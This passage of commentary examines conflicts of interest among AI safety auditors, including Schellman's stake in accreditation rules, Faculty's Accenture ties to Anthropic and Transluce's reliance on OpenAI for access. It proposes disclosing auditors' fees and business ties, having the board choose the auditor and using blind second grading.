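Audit firms also have a stake in these rules. Desai, who runs Schellman, argues that the White House accord should have defined who qualifies as an assessor and what independence requires. She is probably right, and the National Law Review commentary pointed out the same gaps. But Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and strict accreditation rules would bring it business and could exclude small research groups that understand models better. Her proposals for disclosing conflicts and publishing methods would help readers no matter who does the audit. Her proposals on qualifications need more scrutiny, particularly from people who don't sell audits.

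A firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to grade failures leniently, and a stronger one if it also sells the client other services. Anthropic pays for its evaluation by Faculty, whose parent company, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators who signed an open letter say embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

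Unpaid nonprofits can face similar pressure. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to carry out a larger assessment in 2027, and OpenAI decides how much access it gets. The audit report should list the auditor's fees, other business with the developer and any future work under discussion. The board's safety committee should choose the auditor, not the executives whose releases are under review. The committee could also pay a second firm to grade the findings from the same evidence without seeing the first firm's grades, and publish both sets.
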